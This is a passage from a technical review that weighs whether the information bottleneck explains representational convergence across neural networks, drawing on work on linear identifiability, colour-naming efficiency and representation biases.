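Distances also matter if later layers can perform only simple operations. In the task with two groups, a single threshold between kinds 2 and 3 identifies the group in the first network. No single threshold works in the second network, although its neuron also holds the full bit about the group. Mutual information counts whatever the best possible decoder could extract, however complicated the decoder.

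Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, count only what a chosen family V of decoders can extract:

I_V(T→Y) = H(Y) − the lowest average of log₂(1/q(y|t)) over decoders q in V

If V contains the logistic classifiers, which turn a weighted sum into a probability, the first network provides 1 bit about the group and the second only 0.15 bits.

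Dubois and colleagues also replace the compression term. They give the inputs within each class arbitrary labels and measure how well decoders in V can predict them. The best representation lets decoders in V predict the real labels as well as possible, but not distinguish inputs that share a label. They prove that if the input determines the label, any decoder in V that best fits the training examples using such a representation also achieves the lowest possible loss on new ones. Across 562 networks, generalization correlated strongly with how well the hidden representations prevented decoders in V from distinguishing inputs that share a label.

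This repair breaks a tie only when the chosen decoders perform better with one representation than with the other. If the task is to name all four kinds, a linear layer that scores each kind and picks the highest can classify perfectly with either order, so the two orders tie again. The optimum also depends on V, which is part of the network's design. This weakens the first premise, because the data alone no longer determine the optimum.

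Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, used a similar idea to test trained networks. In one of their tasks, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same hidden stimulus, with a strength that varies from trial to trial, and the network has to estimate the stimulus. An ideal hidden layer would hold only the posterior, which is the probability of each stimulus value given both responses. They test for this with a method they call the functional information bottleneck, in which they train separate networks, called probes, to recover the posterior and the original inputs from the hidden layer.

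An earlier study concluded that such networks do represent the posterior, because the hidden layer could be frozen and reused in a network with a third group of neurons. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a layer that merely copies its inputs would pass the same test. Using probes, they found that the hidden layers recoded the inputs instead of reducing them to the posterior. They also found no minimal codes in two other tasks, in which networks had to add two hidden stimuli or track a changing one. These tasks are small, but their optimal answers are known, and the networks trained to solve them did not reach the bottleneck optimum.

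Kalburge and Lengyel also describe a weaker kind of compression, in which irrelevant information remains in the layer but only in directions that don't affect the output of the next linear step. Two networks might then share only the part of their activations that later layers use. A similarity measure applied to all the activations would mix this shared part with the rest.

### Equal predictions and linear maps

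There is a stronger result about geometry, and it doesn't involve compression. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that compute probabilities as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the list of M activations in the last hidden layer, g(y) is the list of output weights for answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers have this form.

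The proof compares two answers, a and b. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = ln[p(a|x)/p(b|x)]

A second network with the same predictions has the same right-hand side. With M pairs of answers whose weight differences are linearly independent, these equations determine f(x) completely. The second network's activations must therefore be f′(x) = A f(x) for some invertible matrix A. The theorem has several conditions:

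- Both networks have the form above, with the same number M of activations in the last hidden layer.
- They give every answer the same probability for every input.
- There are at least M + 1 possible answers, with enough variety in their weights. A language model with 768 final activations and 50,000 tokens can meet this condition, but a ten-class classifier with 512 final activations cannot.
- The conclusion covers the last hidden layer and the output weights, but not earlier layers.

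The theorem would rule out the two networks' different orderings of the four kinds, because the probabilities of the wrong answers determine the geometry. With a linear readout, the most likely wrong answer for an input of kind 1 is kind 2 in the first network and kind 3 in the second, so the two networks cannot make identical predictions.

The proof doesn't assume any penalty on information about the input, but the same equations imply that two inputs with identical predictions have identical activations in the last hidden layer. If the predictions are correct, that layer is a minimal sufficient statistic, because any difference in its activations would change the probability of some answer. The layer would then be optimal in the bottleneck's sense as β goes to infinity, even if training had no tendency to compress.

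Roeder and colleagues found the expected pattern in their experiments. In networks trained to match patches of CIFAR-10 photographs, linear similarity rose with the amount of data and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. Among four sizes of GPT-2, the last hidden layers were more similar across models than three earlier layers were. This comparison goes slightly beyond the theorem, because the four models differ in width. The theorem also doesn't guarantee shared neighbours, since the matrix A can stretch some directions much more than others.

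### When predictions are only nearly equal

Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar representations. They start with a network whose activations form one cluster for each answer, then build a second network by swapping the positions of the clusters along with the matching output weights. Both networks favour the same answers but rank the unlikely ones differently. Longer output weights make both networks more confident, so the unlikely answers have less effect on the KL divergence between their predictions.

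If each input in a dataset has only one label, two networks can both bring their cross-entropy loss as close to zero as desired and still have very different representations. In a simulation, increasing the length of the weights from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001. This correlation is 1 when one representation is an invertible linear map of the other.

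Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with only two activations in the last hidden layer. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost equal test losses, at 1.19 and 1.18, and their canonical correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks' predictions were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

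Close predictions do guarantee similar representations if closeness is measured more strictly. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on the logarithms of the probabilities, so very unlikely answers count too. If this distance is ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the last hidden layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of activations in the layer. For 768 activations, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065. In experiments on artificial data, networks with wider layers were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. Greater capacity may therefore make networks more alike, as Huh and colleagues proposed, without the bottleneck playing any part.

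### Colour names as a test of the optimum

Outside deep learning, the information bottleneck has predicted colour categories that resemble those in human languages. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tested whether languages divide up colours optimally, using the names that speakers of 110 languages had given to 330 colour chips and similar data for American English. In their model, a speaker has a somewhat imprecise idea of a colour and chooses a word, from which a listener infers the colour. X is the speaker's idea, which they represent as a Gaussian distribution around the chip, T is the word, and Y is the colour itself.

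For each language, they found the β that fits best and measured two things. The first was how far the language's score, L/β, lies above the minimum. The second was how much its naming system differs from the optimal one at the same β, on a scale where identical systems score 0. They chose the frequencies of colours in the model using some of the languages and tested it on the others:

| Model | Distance from the optimum | Difference from the optimal system |
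|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rival that counts colour terms | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The languages are therefore close to the bound, and they also resemble the systems on it. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) also reports that small changes in β account for much of the variation between languages.

The second measurement is necessary because a system can be close to the bound without resembling the optimum. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial systems by picking between 3 and 10 colours at random and naming the other colours mostly after the nearest of these. All 800 were close to the bound and tended to be more efficient than human languages, yet 38 per cent were clearly unlike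 every human language in the survey. Carlsson and colleagues then simulated networks that communicated about colours and taught their names to a new generation. The resulting systems were about as efficient as the random ones but more like human languages, so how a system is learned can account for similarities that efficiency alone does not.

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one names a colour and the other must pick it out of two. The 60 successful pairs were as close to the bound as human languages are, though they divided the colours somewhat differently. Their efficiency depended on using discrete words. As the messages became more continuous, the naming systems grew more complex and eventually stopped being efficient. This matters for deep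 networks because their layers usually pass on continuous activations.

The information bottleneck's success with colours also depends on what the categories must predict. Similar colours have overlapping Gaussian distributions, so the optimal categories tend to group neighbouring colours. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, show that optimal categories need not group neighbours in other domains. If a walker only needs to know whether to go straight or turn, the best categories group forward with backward and left with right. For colours, they found that efficiency distinguishes real naming systems from versions with all the hues shifted, and that adding a measure of how convex each category is in colour space barely improves the distinction.

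### The same test on networks

To repeat this test on deep networks, researchers would need a task whose optimal encoder they can compute, such as a small discrete problem or the Gaussian case, and networks with internal noise or coarse activations. They could then find the best-fitting β for each network and measure how far the network is from the bound and how much it differs from the optimal encoder. They should also include near-optimal encoders that look different from the optimal one, like the random colour systems, to check that the measure of resemblance can detect the difference.

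To explain shared representations, researchers would also need to compare how similar networks are to each other with how similar they are to the optimal encoder. If networks are alike because they approach the same optimum, their similarity to it should roughly predict their similarity to each other. Any further similarity must have another cause. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby came closest to this test when they compared the binned encoders of small networks with optimal ones, but they did not report how similar the encoders of their 50 networks were to each other. Conklin and colleagues measured a ratio for language models but did not compute an optimal encoder.

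Shani and colleagues also found, when they compared language models with people, that more efficient representations were not necessarily more like human ones. Smaller models that encode text, such as BERT, agreed with human categories better than much larger models that generate it.

### Language as the endpoint of convergence

Some researchers have directly linked the bottleneck to convergence across models. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on any kind of input converge on the structure of language. They compared 58 models of text, images and point clouds (sets of points that describe three-dimensional shapes).

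Their measure depends on the order in which one compares two models. To compare a vision model with a language model, one finds the ten captions nearest to a given caption in the language model, then the ten photographs nearest to each of the matching photographs in the vision model. The comparison succeeds if the original photograph is among them. Starting in the vision model instead can give a different score:

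| Pair of input types (A and B) | Starting in B | Starting in A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and language | 0.577 | 0.566 | 0.010 |
| Point clouds and language | 0.628 | 0.598 | 0.030 |
| Point clouds and images | 0.720 | 0.674 | 0.046 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the gaps as movement towards language. But they compared finished models, so they did not observe movement, and the gap did not depend on model size. The largest gap does not involve language. They also report gaps in the same direction for every number of neighbours they tried, including one, although they prove in an appendix that the two scores are equal when each input has a single nearest neighbour.

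Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to language models packing their representations more tightly, and their experiments with artificial data show that a difference in density alone can produce such a gap. The measure may therefore reflect which model's activations are denser, whether or not the models' representations are converging. The researchers use the information bottleneck only at this point, to suggest that compression drives representations towards discrete structures like those of language. They do not measure I(X;T) or derive the gap from the information bottleneck objective, and they call their account "an interpretive framework rather than a formal proof".

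### The compression efficiency principle

Dittrich and Kinne (2025) try to explain why deep networks resemble brains in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*. They argue that a system with limited resources does best to rely on features that stay predictive when its surroundings change. In their example, the system cannot see which of two contexts it is in. One feature matches the target in both contexts, while another matches it in one and is its opposite in the other.

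If the contexts are equally common, the unreliable feature gives no information on average, so a system that relies on it needs 1 extra bit per observation to encode the target. A system that relies on the stable feature needs extra bits only to learn the rule, and the number of extra bits grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of observations. A system could instead memorize a separate correction for each context, but if a stable rule takes 200 bits to store and each correction takes 20, the corrections take more bits than the rule once there are more than ten contexts.

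This derivation is sound under its assumptions, but it concerns the penalty for wrong predictions, not the information in a representation. A network that keeps both features but uses only the stable one makes the same predictions as a network that has discarded the other feature. The principle could therefore explain why two systems use the same features, but not why they would lose the same information or arrange their inputs alike. Dittrich and Kinne use the information bottleneck only as background and do not consider it a settled explanation of how deep networks train.

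They also describe the obvious alternative, that brains and networks are alike because they share natural images, tasks and some architectural features. To test it, they propose keeping the data and architecture fixed while varying how the context changes during training. If the alternative is enough, a network's accuracy on familiar data should largely explain how closely it resembles the brain. Their own principle predicts an extra benefit when the context changes match those that animals encounter.

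### Easily learned features

Similarity scores can also be high because networks share a few prominent features. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two features of its input, one a linear function of the input and the other a more complicated function. The network learned both perfectly, but the linear feature accounted for more than half the variance in the last hidden layer and the complicated one for only about 5 per cent.

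A difference this large can dominate a comparison. If a layer held only two independent yes-or-no features, and the easy one had ten times the variance of the hard one, the layer's CKA would be 0.995 with a layer that held only the easy feature and 0.10 with a layer that held only the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. In some cases, networks trained on hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks.

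One cause of the difference in variance is that networks usually learn easy features first. The difference shrank when researchers trained a network on the hard feature first. Another cause is that networks may be able to compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, two networks can use different intermediate features to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and these features can discard different information. The networks then give the same answers, but neither representation is a recoding of the other.

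These results weaken the case for the bottleneck. A high similarity score may reflect features that are easy to extract, whether or not they belong to an optimal representation. Networks that solve the same task can also retain different information, which should not happen if they all reach a unique optimum.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

The rival explanations overlap, because shared data are a starting point for all of them. The bottleneck explanation adds that networks become alike by discarding the same information. Neither Balestriero and LeCun's theorem nor linear identifiability needs this step. Several experiments could show whether it matters:

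| Experiment | If the bottleneck makes networks alike | If another cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Compare networks that cannot lose information with networks that can, at equal accuracy | Those that lose information are more alike | Both groups are equally alike |
| Make the predictions of two networks agree more closely, including on unlikely answers, without changing I(X;T) | Similarity follows each network's closeness to the optimal encoder | Similarity in the last hidden layer follows the agreement in predictions |
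| Add a feature that is easy to extract but irrelevant to the target | Trained networks lose it | Networks keep it, and it raises their similarity |
| Change the order in which networks learn features | The final representations are the same | The final representations differ |

There is already some evidence on the last two. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu's networks still separated classes that shared a label. Saxe and colleagues' linear networks lost some irrelevant information, but that information was no easier to extract than the relevant information. The effect of training on the hard feature first also counts against the bottleneck, since the order of learning does not change the bottleneck's optimum.

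The most direct test would use networks with invertible hidden layers, which lose no information. If these networks share as many neighbours as ordinary networks do, losing information cannot be what makes networks alike. A defender could reply that the relevant compression is geometric, but the explanation would then need an objective that refers to distances, and the information bottleneck's objective does not.
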